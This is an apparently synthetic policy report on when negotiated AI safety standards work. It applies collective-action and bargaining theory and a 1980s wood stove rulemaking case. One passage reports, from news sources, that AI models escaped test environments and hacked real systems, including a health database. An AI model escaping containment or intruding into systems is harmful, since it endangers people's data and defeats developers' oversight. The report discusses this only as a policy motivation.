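# When multi-stakeholder standards work if the public benefits and developers pay

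## Who pays for safety standards and who benefits

A multi-stakeholder standard is a rule for products or conduct that several kinds of party write together, usually makers, public-interest groups and governments. Such standards cover timber, garment factories and wood stoves. Bodies such as the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum now work on them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the few companies that build them. A particular difficulty with safety standards is that the developer, the firm that builds the product, pays to meet them, while the beneficiaries, the people they protect, usually don't buy the product or help write the standard.

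A recent decision by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, shows the split between who pays and who benefits. In November 2026 it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of building a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends on how developers choose to build it. The company wanted better security around the model's weights (the numbers a thief would have to copy) and better alignment, so that the model would behave more as its makers intend. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and gave outside evaluators "employee-like access".

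Delay costs Anthropic money because new models drive its usage and revenue, according to the company's prospectus, as described in Wang and Soni's *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a late model cost the company 5% of six weeks' sales (an illustration, not an estimate), it would lose nearly $400 million. Dozens of engineers have also moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and more than 100 others are following them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Losing ground to competitors may matter more than the lost sales or the staff moves. Amodei, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), called six weeks "very substantial"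 in a field where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Not everyone believes the delay cost much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points to products that shipped on schedule and a share price that rose about 7% that morning, though index funds had to buy the stock that day anyway. It also points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, so outsiders can't confirm the delay. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) offers a partial remedy by proposing a fixed wait that starts when the developer files a digital fingerprint of the exact model with an auditor.

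The benefits of safety standards go to people other than the developers who pay for them. Johnson reports that during the summer of 2026, models from several developers escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked into real systems. Wang and Soni mention a report that an OpenAI model breached Australia's health-system database. Better containment protects patients with records in such a database, even if they have never bought anything from an AI company, and the developer cannot charge them for that protection.

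Let C be the developer's cost of a safety measure, b the developer's own gain from it (fewer lawsuits, more trusting customers) and B the gain to everyone else, which economists call an externality. A developer that cares only about profit adopts the measure when b > C, but society as a whole is better off whenever b + B > C. A safety standard is therefore useful when b < C < b + B, and the larger B is, the wider this range becomes.

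### Wilson's table

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted regulation by who bears the costs and who receives the benefits. Each can be concentrated on an identifiable few or diffuse, meaning spread thinly across many. *Models of Regulation* (DeLong, 1982) summarises the four kinds of politics that result from the four combinations. Wilson introduced the idea in *Political Organizations* and developed it in a 1980 book he edited, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. The examples in the table come from a Stanford GSB course slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001).

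| | Concentrated benefits | Diffuse benefits |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated costs** | Interest group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Diffuse costs** | Client politics (rivers and harbours) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

Frontier AI safety falls under entrepreneurial politics, because a handful of developers pay and the general public benefits. The name reflects Wilson's view that such rules need an entrepreneur, perhaps a campaigner or a legislator, to build support among people who would otherwise stay quiet. Harbour works are an example of the opposite case, client politics, because one port gets a deeper channel and every taxpayer pays a few cents.

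The table has a weakness that matters for AI. The law professor Peter Schuck, whose objection DeLong relays, asked about the common situation in which no one knows how the costs and benefits will fall. In AI, people disagree even about the size of B. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade above 10%, while President Trump has called AI fear a "hoax". People with such different views can agree on who would pay for a standard and still disagree about whether it is worth having.

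### Why the few organise better than the many

The usual explanation for the beneficiaries' silence comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that rational people in a large group will not act on a common interest even if every one of them would gain from it. One person's contribution makes almost no difference to the result, and each person enjoys the result whether or not they contributed, so each leaves the work to the others. Olson allowed exceptions for quite small groups and for groups that can coerce their members or offer them a separate reward for joining.

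OpenStax's *Special interest politics* gives an example in which a clean-air rule costs ten companies $8 million each and gives each of about 340 million Americans a benefit worth $10. The total benefit is $3.4 billion, more than forty times the total cost of $80 million. If a lobbying effort had a one-in-a-hundred chance of deciding whether the rule passes, that chance would be worth $80,000 to each company, enough to pay for a fair amount of a lobbyist's time, but only ten cents to each citizen.

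Olson found this pattern in the American lobbying of the time. Of 1,247 organisations in a congressional index of lobbies, 825 represented business, and of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Frontier AI is even more concentrated. The US government has pre-release testing agreements with five developers, few enough to agree easily on a common position. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* lists them as Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.

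Congress has passed strict clean-air laws over the objections of polluters, and Wilson's table has a cell for such cases. A version of Olson's argument that Melnick quotes therefore goes too far in holding that lawmaking will systematically underrepresent the citizen's interest in clean air. The sociologists Oliver and Marwell offer a reason in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*. Large groups do act less often when the cost of a collective good rises with the number of people who share it. But if the cost hardly varies with numbers, a large group has the advantage, because it has more resources and is more likely to contain a critical mass of keen and well-equipped people. Drafting a safety standard costs about the same whether it protects a million people or a billion. So a few determined representatives could act for everyone who benefits from AI safety, provided that someone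 funds them and developers have a reason to listen.

### Where the split is not clean

Developers also lose when AI goes wrong, and sometimes when a rival's AI goes wrong. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation to the whole industry. Each developer therefore has a selfish reason to want the others to be careful. But an industry's reputation is a collective good, so a firm can free-ride by staying outside a standard or ignoring it while still benefiting from that reputation. Olson predicted that small groups would make some voluntary effort, but less than would be best for the group, and that the largest members would carry more than their share.

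Careful conduct can also help a developer recruit. thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rival companies grew more interested in the practice once candidates told them this. This raises b, though it is hard to know by how much. Anthropic itself told investors that the returns on its safety spending are unclear.

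A standard can also profit a developer by hurting its competitors. Suppose compliance costs a flat $10 million. That is well under 0.1% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue, but it could put a start-up out of business. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected to Amodei's proposals on these grounds, arguing that rules only firms with large legal teams can afford let incumbents "close the club behind them", in Freedom Bunker's paraphrase. The economist George Stigler argued more generally that industries as a rule acquire regulation for their own benefit, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* applies this to developers who ask for rules. When a standards body or regulator comes to serve the firms it is meant to constrain, this is usually called capture. On that reading, AI standards would become an example of Wilson's client politics, with a few incumbents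 gaining and everyone else facing higher prices and fewer choices.

How far the complaint holds depends mostly on the threshold at which a rule applies. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House's vetting of AI models would exempt lower-cost software and cover only top-tier American products, according to people familiar with it. A threshold like that spares start-ups but also leaves more firms outside the rule.

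A standard can serve the public even when private firms profit from it. Wansley (2015) argues that when powerful private groups oppose a rule in the public interest, the best strategy is sometimes to set other private interests against them. In AI, that might mean building up the firms that sell testing and security, which would then have a concentrated interest in defending a demanding standard.

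### Kinds of standard

Roberts and Ziosi explain in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that technical compatibility standards need little outside incentive because companies can see the benefit for themselves. Railways that build to the same gauge, for example, can run trains on each other's track. Safety standards lack this incentive. When a rule limits the smoke from wood stoves, the maker pays for the redesign and the neighbours breathe the cleaner air. Standards for harms to third parties therefore typically need regulation, reputation or commercial pressure behind them.

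In *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, Yoo (2026) thinks the safety view misses much of what AI standards are for. Data providers, model developers and the firms that adapt and deploy models increasingly build AI systems together, and they need standards to define interfaces and settle who does what. Yoo expects these standards to reduce many risks as a side effect. That is plausible for faults that also annoy paying customers, but less plausible for harms to people outside the supply chain, such as the Australian patient.

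Three other terms describe the form of rules and who backs them. A code of practice sets out conduct by which firms can meet a broader duty; the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does this for duties in the EU's AI Act. A certification scheme adds a check and a certificate that buyers can see. PEFC (2006), for example, endorses forest certification schemes that meet its requirements. Certification works best when a few big buyers insist on it, and Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will happen readily in AI, where customers are spread across every sector. A self-regulatory organisation is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry, usually under a public supervisor. Olson's example is the state bar association. Many American states require every practising lawyer to join one, which prevents free riding.

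Formal standards bodies work by consensus, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The process must also try to take all parties' views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus need not mean unanimity, according to a note to the entry *consensus* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's official vocabulary, but the ISO/IEC procedural rules do require "the resolution of substantial objections". PEFC uses the same definition of consensus for forest standards.

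Requiring opposition to be "sustained" favors developers with full-time standards staff, who can keep up an objection for years. Beneficiaries who never sent anyone to the meeting cannot object, and a committee can easily mistake their silence for agreement.

### Four measures of success

Theorists propose several conditions for a standard to succeed, starting with a credible threat of regulation. Testing them requires measures of success, and this report uses four: whether the parties reached agreement, how demanding the agreement was compared with what firms already did, how far firms complied, and whether the harm fell.

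Agreement is the easiest measure to observe, but it is the weakest evidence that a standard works. By early August 2026 the White House had finalised a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Its terms are secret, and neither side has to publish results or disclose who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Semafor's columnist suggests that not much of a test exists yet. Either way, outsiders can assess the framework only on whether the parties agreed.

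Agreements can also go unused. The UK's AI Security Institute has long-standing arrangements to test models from the major developers, yet Anthropic did not give it Claude Mythos 5.1 before release in September 2026, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports. Most international AI standards also have low adoption, according to the 50 experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed, with a few exceptions such as ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation.

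High compliance can also be misleading unless we know how demanding the standard was. If negotiators write down what every developer already does, they will get quick agreement and perfect compliance without changing what developers do.

The public cares about the reduction in harm, but for rare disasters that is the hardest effect to detect. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5% a year and a standard halves it. Three years would pass without a catastrophe about 93% of the time with the standard and about 86% of the time without it. Such a period is very weak evidence that the standard works, so frontier AI standards have to be judged mostly by how demanding they are and whether anyone independent has checked that developers meet them.

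## What theory says makes a negotiated standard hold

A developer that loses money on a safety measure will agree to it only if refusing looks worse. Economists have studied this choice mostly in pollution control, where governments often accept a promise from industry, called a voluntary agreement, in place of a law. Scholars of public administration have studied the same problem by comparing case studies of negotiations to find what the successful ones shared. Economists put most weight on threats, while many of the administration scholars put more weight on trust. They disagree most about talks in which nobody can threaten the firms.

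### Bargaining under the threat of a law

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator and a polluting firm negotiating when a legislature may pass a law if they fail to agree. Each side compares any offer with what it expects to get without an agreement. *Voluntary Environmental Actions*, a set of teaching slides that draws on Charles Kolstad's textbook *Environmental Economics*, describes a game of this kind in three moves. The regulator offers a target or makes no offer, the firm accepts or rejects any offer, and if there is no deal, the legislature passes a law with probability p.

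Suppose the law would require L units of protection at a cost to firms of c per unit, while the agreement would require a units at a cost of k per unit. The agreement is usually cheaper per unit (k < c) because firms can choose their own methods. Firms that care only about cost accept when

k × a ≤ p × c × L

and a public side that cares only about protection accepts when

a ≥ p × L

Suppose a law would deliver 100 units at a cost to firms of 1 per unit, and has a 30% chance of passing if talks fail. Without a deal, firms expect to pay 30 and the public side expects to get 30 units. An agreement would cost firms 0.8 per unit, so they will accept a target of up to 37.5 units (0.8 × 37.5 = 30). Any target between 30 and 37.5 units therefore leaves both sides at least as well off as no deal.

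| Chance of the law | Least the public side accepts | Most that firms accept | Worth of the firms' maximum if the public discounts promises by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 30 | 37.5 | 26.25 |
| 90% | 90 | 112.5 | 78.75 |

Tripling the chance of the law triples the protection firms will agree to. At 90%, they would even accept more protection than the law requires, because each unit costs them less under the agreement. Segerson and Miceli similarly find that a likelier law generally leads to more abatement, and that a likely enough one can, but need not, raise the agreed level to the social optimum. The regulatory threat is the law's chance multiplied by its cost to firms, so a 30% chance of a law that costs them 100 is the same threat as a 60% chance of one that costs 50.

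With no threat, firms offer nothing beyond the safety improvements that profit alone would bring. *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010) sets the zero point of its scale where a firm has already made every improvement that pays for itself.

The worked example assumes that both sides are risk-neutral (a 30% chance of 100 units is worth 30 to the public), that benefits are proportional (the hundredth unit protects people as much as the first), and that signing the agreement rules out the law. If firms thought the law was just as likely after they signed, they would gain nothing by signing and would offer nothing. Dropping the first two assumptions tends to make a deal easier. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, each further unit costs the firm more and benefits society less, so both sides prefer a moderate target they can be sure of to a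 gamble between a strict law and no law. The regulator also saves the effort of getting a bill passed.

Regulators can give firms extra benefits for agreeing. Innes and Sam (2008) describe Performance Track, a programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency offered participants less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits.

The outcome also depends on who negotiates for the public. The regulator in the slides maximises net social benefit, which includes firms' costs. If each unit of protection is worth 2 to society, the net gain per unit is 1 under the law and 1.2 under the agreement. That regulator would accept as few as 25 units from the agreement in place of 30 from the law (25 × 1.2 = 30 × 1), while beneficiaries who don't pay the costs would insist on 30.

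### Checking and enforcing the promise

A target is worth less to the public if nobody can tell whether firms have met it. Suppose the public side discounts an unverifiable promise by 30%. The most that firms would offer under a 30% threat, 37.5 units, is then worth only 26.25 to the public. That is less than the 30 units expected from waiting, so the deal fails even though both sides would have gained from a deal that firms kept.

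A stronger threat of legislation doesn't make the deal worthwhile for the public. When the law has a 90% chance of passing, the firms' best offer is worth 78.75 to the public, less than its fallback of 90. With these costs, the public can accept a discount of at most 20%, however likely the law is, because the only surplus to share is the 20% that firms save on each unit. That saving also limits what the parties can spend on verification. If independent verification adds 0.1 to the cost of each unit, firms will still accept 33.3 units, and the public can believe the number. If it adds more than 0.2, the saving is gone and no deal is possible.

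Even when the public can see a breach, someone has to punish it. Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, notes that almost no voluntary agreements are legally binding, apart from a few in the Netherlands and Belgium. The regulator can punish a breach only by going back to the legislature. Because that takes time and firms give less weight to future costs, a firm may even sign with no intention of complying, just to delay the law.

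In the worked example, suppose the law would come three years after a breach and firms discount future costs by 10% a year. The 30 they expect to pay is then equivalent to about 22.5 today. That is enough to make them honour about 28 units, which is below the public side's minimum.

In Glachant's model, lobbying weakens the law that would replace the agreement. This makes the agreement look better by comparison, but it also weakens the punishment for breaking it. Glachant found that under these conditions an agreement never reaches the social optimum, although it is sometimes better than the law weakened by lobbying. Xepapadeas (2004) suggests that a successful scheme may need some mandatory features, so that firms comply as well as sign.

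### Concessions that head off a stronger law

Firms can also reduce the threat of legislation. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) assumed that consumers must spend time and money to campaign for a law. Firms can therefore deter a campaign by voluntarily doing enough that what consumers would still gain from a law isn't worth the effort.

Suppose a campaign costs the equivalent of 20 units of protection and has a 30% chance of winning the 100-unit law. The expected gain is 30 units, so the campaign is worth running. But if firms have already delivered 34 units on their own, a win adds only 66, the expected gain drops to 19.8, and the campaign is no longer worth running. The firms have spent 27.2 to avoid an expected cost of 30. The public also benefits, because it gets 34 units without funding a campaign.

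The public does much worse if its side struggles to organise. If the campaign costs 28 instead of 20, 7 units are enough to stop it. Campaigning is expensive for the large, scattered groups Olson describes, so firms can stop them with a small concession. The would-be campaigners save their 28, but the other beneficiaries get 7 units instead of the 30 they could have expected.

Maxwell and colleagues found some evidence that firms respond to the threat of regulation. They used membership in conservation groups as a rough measure of that threat, and releases of toxic chemicals fell as membership grew. But growing membership may also mean more customers and employees who dislike pollution.

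Fleckinger and Glachant reached a gloomier result for regulators who prefer to negotiate. In their game the firm first cuts pollution by an amount r on its own. The regulator then bargains with it and, if bargaining fails, decides how hard to push a bill. Raising the bill's chance p costs the regulator effort γ(p), and each extra bit of probability costs more than the last. The regulator pushes until

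γ′(p) = U(q*) − U(r)

where U(q*) is social welfare under the best law and U(r) is welfare with the firm's own effort alone. The more the firm has already done, the smaller the right-hand side becomes and the less hard the regulator pushes. The firm then faces a weaker threat when it negotiates, and the final agreement leaves society worse off than if the firm had done nothing beforehand.

This result depends on the order of events and on what the regulator can influence. If the regulator can only legislate, early action by the firm raises welfare. If the probability of a law is fixed and the regulator's effort goes into making the law stricter, early action doesn't change welfare. In a 2003 model by Lyon and Maxwell, which Fleckinger and Glachant discuss, the regulator first tries for a tax and offers a subsidised agreement only if that fails, and early action again raises welfare. So we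 can't tell from a developer's unilateral safety measure alone whether it is a real gain or a cheap way to calm lawmakers.

### Free riders and reluctant firms

When firms decide separately rather than as one, each would prefer the others to sign, because the agreement heads off the law for all of them. Segerson and Miceli found that this can make an agreement less likely, but it doesn't always prevent one. Dawson and Segerson, in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that faces a tax if it misses its environmental goals and found that a sub-group of firms still has reason to take part.

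With the numbers above, ten equal firms share the law's expected cost of 30, so each expects to pay 3. To deliver 30 units at 0.8 each, they need to spend 24. Eight firms can cover that at 3 apiece and be no worse off than if they waited for the law. If one of the eight left, the other seven would have to pay about 3.4 each and would rather risk the law, so the one that left would gain nothing. The remaining two of the ten firms pay nothing and still avoid the law.

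With a target of 37.5 units, however, the total cost rises to 30 and all ten firms must pay, so the agreement fails if even one firm free rides. In this example, free riding limits how demanding a standard can be well before it rules out any standard. An industry can therefore have a stable agreement that several firms don't join, but the standard will probably be modest.

Requiring every firm to sign creates a different problem. In *A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Manzini (2000) found a "toughest firm principle": the firm most hostile to controls essentially determines the outcome. Broad coverage is therefore likely to work better when a law or a large buyer extends the terms to holdouts than when negotiators wait for every firm to agree. Because there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, one refusal also leaves a larger gap in coverage than it would among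 hundreds of factories.

### What 137 negotiations had in common

Models like these leave out most of what happens during negotiations. Ansell and Gash reviewed 137 cases in *Collaborative Governance in Theory and Practice* (2008). In each, a public agency brought outside parties into a formal process to decide policy together, aiming for consensus. Ansell and Gash had planned to code the cases and analyze them statistically, but the studies used inconsistent terms and left out too much data. Instead, they built a model from one batch of cases and revised it against three more batches.

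Ansell and Gash found that three starting conditions matter most: how unequal the parties are in power and resources, what incentives they have to take part, and whether they have a history of conflict or cooperation. Even bitter opponents can negotiate well if neither can get anywhere without the other, and a deadlock that harms both sides sometimes pushes them to try. In Nevada, talks about a tortoise succeeded after a court refused to strike down its emergency listing as an endangered species, which closed off the courts as an alternative. Conversely, parties that trust each other and share values may fail to collaborate because each can get what it wants alone. Ansell and Gash also report that incentives often depend on the "shadow of the state", such as a threat of regulation, which is close to the economists' point about fallbacks.

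Ansell and Gash describe a cycle in which face-to-face dialogue, trust, commitment to the process, shared understanding and early results reinforce one another once talks begin. Good leadership helps, particularly when power is unequal. Clear ground rules, openness to everyone affected, and a single forum for deciding the question also help.

Ansell and Gash's sample leans towards American cases and disputes over natural resources, and neighbours who share a river depend on each other in a way that an AI developer and a member of the public do not. Most of the studies assessed whether the parties negotiated in good faith, reached consensus and felt satisfied. Few measured whether the resulting policy worked, so Ansell and Gash could not judge whether collaboration works better than ordinary regulation. Their cases are therefore mainly evidence about whether parties reach agreement, the weakest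 of the four measures of success. Published case studies also tend to miss talks that never started, so the sample can't show how often firms stay away because nothing threatens them.

Emerson, Nabatchi and Balogh (2012), in *An Integrative Framework for Collaborative Governance*, differ from Ansell and Gash first in their definition, which covers arrangements that companies or civic groups start. Ansell and Gash require a public agency to take the lead. Emerson, Nabatchi and Balogh also name four drivers (leadership, consequential incentives, interdependence and uncertainty) and propose that collaboration needs at least one of them to begin. They treat politics as a surrounding influence that can change at any time. In bargaining terms, an election can raise or lower p during the talks. Finally, they separate a collaboration's actions, such as enacting a rule, from the impacts of those actions.

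### What a seat is worth

In the worked example, if the beneficiaries' representative can veto a deal and a veto leaves a 30% chance of the law, the representative can hold the agreement to at least 30 units. If the representative has a seat but no veto, the firms can outvote them and agree on less than 30 units. If the representative has a veto but there is no prospect of a law, they can only choose between a weak standard and none.

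This makes a credible exit valuable, which is in tension with Ansell and Gash's advice. They find that parties take part more readily when they have no other venue, but closing the other venues also removes leverage from whoever had the better alternative. Barbara Gray, whose work they cite, observed that environmentalists preferred traditional congressional hearings because they believed they had an advantage there. If the environmentalists had given up that route to join a negotiation, an agreement might have become more likely but also weaker.

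Money matters because technical negotiations are long. Ansell and Gash found that weaker parties often have no organisation to speak for them, lack the expertise, or cannot spare the time. In Ontario, firms used informal channels to senior officials to get around collaborative talks on job training and workplace safety, and the talks failed. Mary English, in a study Ansell and Gash reviewed, argues that representation gets harder as the affected people become more diffuse and the problem more long-term. The risks of frontier AI are extreme in both respects. Funding the weaker side helps, but some scholars worry that an agency may co-opt the groups it empowers.

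A government negotiator can only partly substitute for the beneficiaries. Hansen (1997) found that voluntary agreements can raise compliance costs and reduce social welfare. Giving the legislature an effective veto reduces that danger but doesn't remove it.

### The six conditions

These arguments yield six conditions under which a negotiated standard should be demanding and should hold.

| Condition | Why it matters | Main support |
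|---|---|---|
| A credible regulatory threat | Without one, firms offer only what already pays for itself | Segerson and Miceli; Maxwell and colleagues; Ansell and Gash |
| A gain for developers from agreeing | If agreeing saves firms nothing, there is no surplus to share | *Voluntary Environmental Actions*; Fleckinger and Glachant |
| Representatives of the beneficiaries with real leverage | Firms can outvote or outlast a weak representative | Ansell and Gash; indirectly Hansen |
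| Coverage of nearly all firms that matter | A demanding target leaves no room for free riders | Segerson and Miceli; partly Dawson and Segerson |
| Independent verification | The public discounts promises that it cannot check | The worked example; indirectly Glachant |
| Sanctions for breach | A firm may otherwise sign only to delay the law | Glachant; Xepapadeas |

The threat of regulation has the broadest support. In *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, a review of theory and evidence, Segerson (2018) cites several scholars who argue that voluntary approaches are most likely to work when backed by a strong regulatory threat. Verification has the least support, partly because economists have rarely studied it. Glachant notes that models of these agreements usually assume perfect enforcement, which leaves nothing for an independent checker to do. The case for independent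 verification rests mostly on the argument that people discount promises they can't check.

The conditions also affect one another. A strong threat can lead to verification and coverage, because firms that fear a harsh law may accept audits and press their competitors to join. But the standard still needs both, as the failed deal at a 90% threat illustrates.

### Whether trust can replace leverage

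Many scholars of collaboration think the bargaining model misses the point of talking because it takes each side's aims and costs as fixed. The planning scholars Judith Innes and David Booher, whose work Emerson and colleagues draw on, argued in 1999 that the process of building consensus matters in itself, and that its most important effect may be to change the direction of a complex, uncertain situation. On this view, people who start with little leverage can still get an agreement, because the parties learn about the problem and come to trust each other. Ansell and Gash add that "small wins", which are early, concrete successes such as joint fact-finding, build trust and so make larger steps possible.

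The worked example can show much of this. Suppose engineers from both sides find a method that cuts the agreement's cost from 0.8 to 0.6 per unit. Firms facing a 30% threat would then accept up to 50 units. Or suppose the public side comes to trust the firms enough to discount their promises by 10% instead of 30%. The 37.5-unit offer is then worth 33.75, and the deal that failed before goes through. But with no threat, firms offer nothing at either cost. Trust helps in that case only if the talks change what firms want or show them that a measure pays for itself.

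Ansell and Gash give the trust view only partial support. They found that trust is hard to build when the parties don't need each other much, because each keeps considering its alternatives. They advise against starting talks when antagonism is high and no small wins are expected. But they found that parties often recognise their interdependence during the talks. For example, a developer might learn how badly a competitor's accident would hurt its own business.

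In *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution*, Suter, Segerson and colleagues (2010) ran experiments on schemes that combine voluntary action with a threatened tax. They found that the severity of the tax and the opportunity to communicate were both critical to the outcome. Because the schemes all included a threat, the results are poor evidence of what communication can achieve without one.

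Finding a lot of trust in successful negotiations wouldn't show whether trust can replace leverage, because a threat can keep people negotiating long enough for trust to grow. Studies of US negotiated rulemaking have a similar limit, since the agency can usually write a rule itself if the talks fail. Following one forum with the same members while the threat changes would be more informative. If the standard depends on leverage, new commitments should weaken and compliance should slip soon after the threat fades, even if the members still get on well. If trust can replace leverage, the standard should stay demanding for years after the threat fades.

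Well-run talks that were never backed by a threat would test the trust view more directly. The view needs cases where firms in such talks accepted costs they could have avoided, and where an outsider confirmed that they kept their word.

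## Wood stoves and appliances: negotiated federal rules

A US federal agency usually drafts a rule itself, publishes the proposal for written comment and then issues a final version. In negotiated rulemaking, the agency first invites the people the rule will affect to bargain over the draft. Harter (1982) proposed this in *Negotiating Regulations* because he thought ordinary rulemaking had become slow, expensive and adversarial. The agency can still write the rule alone if the talks fail, so firms usually negotiate under the threat of regulation.

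### How an agency negotiates a rule

Under the Negotiated Rulemaking Act (Congress, *Public Law 101-648*, 1990), an agency first considers whether the subject suits negotiation. It looks for a limited number of identifiable interests, a balanced set of people to represent them, and a reasonable chance of consensus within a fixed time. The agency then announces its plan publicly, and anyone the rule would significantly affect can apply for a seat on the committee. The U.S. Code (2010) normally limits the committee to 25 members, at least one of them from the agency.

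The committee meets in public and tries to agree on a text. Consensus means that every member concurs, unless all of them accept a looser test (Coglianese, 1997, *Assessing Consensus*). Any member can therefore block the committee's text, but not the final rule. If the committee agrees, the agency usually publishes the text as its proposal, takes comments from the public and issues a final rule. The law does not require the agency to publish the committee's text, according to the *Negotiated Rulemaking Act* guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States. Anyone with legal standing can still sue over the final rule, and courts give it no extra deference for having been negotiated (Freeman and Langbein, 2000, *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*).

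The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried the method before the Act, first on penalties for truck engines. An engine that missed the emission standard could not be sold, and EPA had been reluctant to set a tough standard with such a severe penalty. In 1977 Congress told EPA to base standards on the best engines and let makers who fell short keep selling if they paid a fine. Doniger (1987), in *Negotiated Rulemaking at EPA*, describes the talks from the perspective of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the environmental group he represented. NRDC wanted a workable fine because it would remove the excuse for weak standards. The makers wanted one in case a new engine failed its tests at the last minute. The negotiators settled the amounts on the final day by trying different formulas on a budget official's portable computer. This case suggests that a harsh penalty can lead to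 a weaker standard if the regulator is afraid to use it.

### What brought the stove makers to the table

Americans bought millions of wood stoves after the oil price rises of the 1970s. By the mid-1980s they were installing between 670,000 and a million new ones a year, and wood smoke had become a dominant source of air pollution in some parts of the country. One stove does little harm, but when many homes in a valley have one, all the residents breathe the combined smoke.

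New York State and NRDC sued EPA in 1984 for failing to regulate a group of often carcinogenic compounds found in wood smoke. Early in 1985, one EPA employee expected a standard to take 15 years. EPA then settled the suit by promising to propose a stove standard by January 1987 and finish it a year later, whether or not anyone negotiated.

The makers worried more about having to meet different rules in each state. Oregon and Colorado had set inconsistent limits, and more states were threatening to set their own. Even if one stove could meet every limit, its maker would have to test it separately in most states, and Doniger describes these as small companies with limited means. State officials used the threat as leverage, saying they would join a good federal standard but set their own limits if the talks produced a bad one or none.

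NRDC wanted to negotiate because EPA normally wrote such standards through technical exchanges with the industry, which outsiders found hard to follow. Its lawyer and the manufacturers' lawyer independently suggested negotiating.

The committee met six times between March and August 1986. Its members came from EPA, the Wood Heating Alliance (the stove makers' trade association), individual stove makers, catalyst producers, test laboratories, state air agencies, NRDC and the Consumer Federation of America. An observer from the White House budget office, which could reject the final rule, also attended. EPA excluded a few matters from negotiation beforehand, including its deadline and the principle that the limits should reflect the best demonstrated technology.

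Lack of money nearly kept the Consumer Federation, one of the public's representatives, from taking part. It said it could not join without a grant from the committee's $32,500 pool. Doniger called the cost to NRDC "enormous" and warned that NRDC would skip many future negotiations unless someone reimbursed it. He would not take the money from industry because other environmental groups might suspect that industry had bought a compromise.

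### What each side traded

The negotiators argued mainly about how many grams of smoke particles a stove could emit per hour. NRDC, the states and the Consumer Federation bargained as a bloc. Catalytic stoves got a separate, lower limit because they pass the smoke through a coated honeycomb that burns off much of it, though the coating wears out.

| Grams per hour, for stoves made from 1990 | NRDC and allies' offer, July 1986 | Makers' offer, July 1986 | Agreed limit |
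|---|---|---|---|
| Catalytic stoves | 3.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Other stoves | 6.9 | 8.9 | 7.5 |

Stove makers got the limit they wanted for catalytic stoves, while the limit for non-catalytic stoves was closer to what NRDC and its allies wanted. Somewhat looser limits applied from 1988.

During the July session, the makers suggested they might withdraw. EPA replied that it would write a stricter standard without them, and a representative of state regulators reminded them that several states had rules ready. The makers stayed, presumably because withdrawing had become worse for them than accepting the deal.

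Timing also mattered a great deal to stove makers, because sales are seasonal and a few months' delay at a test laboratory could disrupt a whole year's production. The committee agreed that if the queue for tests grew longer than six months, EPA would issue temporary certificates based on makers' own data. If a stove with a temporary certificate later failed badly, EPA would withdraw the certificate within 72 hours. Makers also accepted random re-testing. The arrangement helped makers a great deal and placed little burden on the public, and EPA would probably not have thought of it without the talks. Scholars who stress dialogue expect this kind of gain, although the makers were under threat throughout.

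Small makers were less well represented. The Alliance charged dues in proportion to production, which tied it to the larger firms, and EPA assumed from the start that many small makers would close. The committee gave firms that made fewer than 2,000 stoves annually an extra year to comply.

### The stove rule after 1988

EPA published the final rule in February 1988, 749 days after announcing the negotiation. Makers had to submit each model line to an EPA-accredited laboratory and could sell it only if it passed, according to EPA's *Compliance Requirements for 1988 NSPS for Residential Wood Heaters*. This gave the rule independent verification and a simple sanction. Makers also faced the threat and gained from a single national standard, and the public had well-equipped representatives, but the rule's coverage was its weak point.

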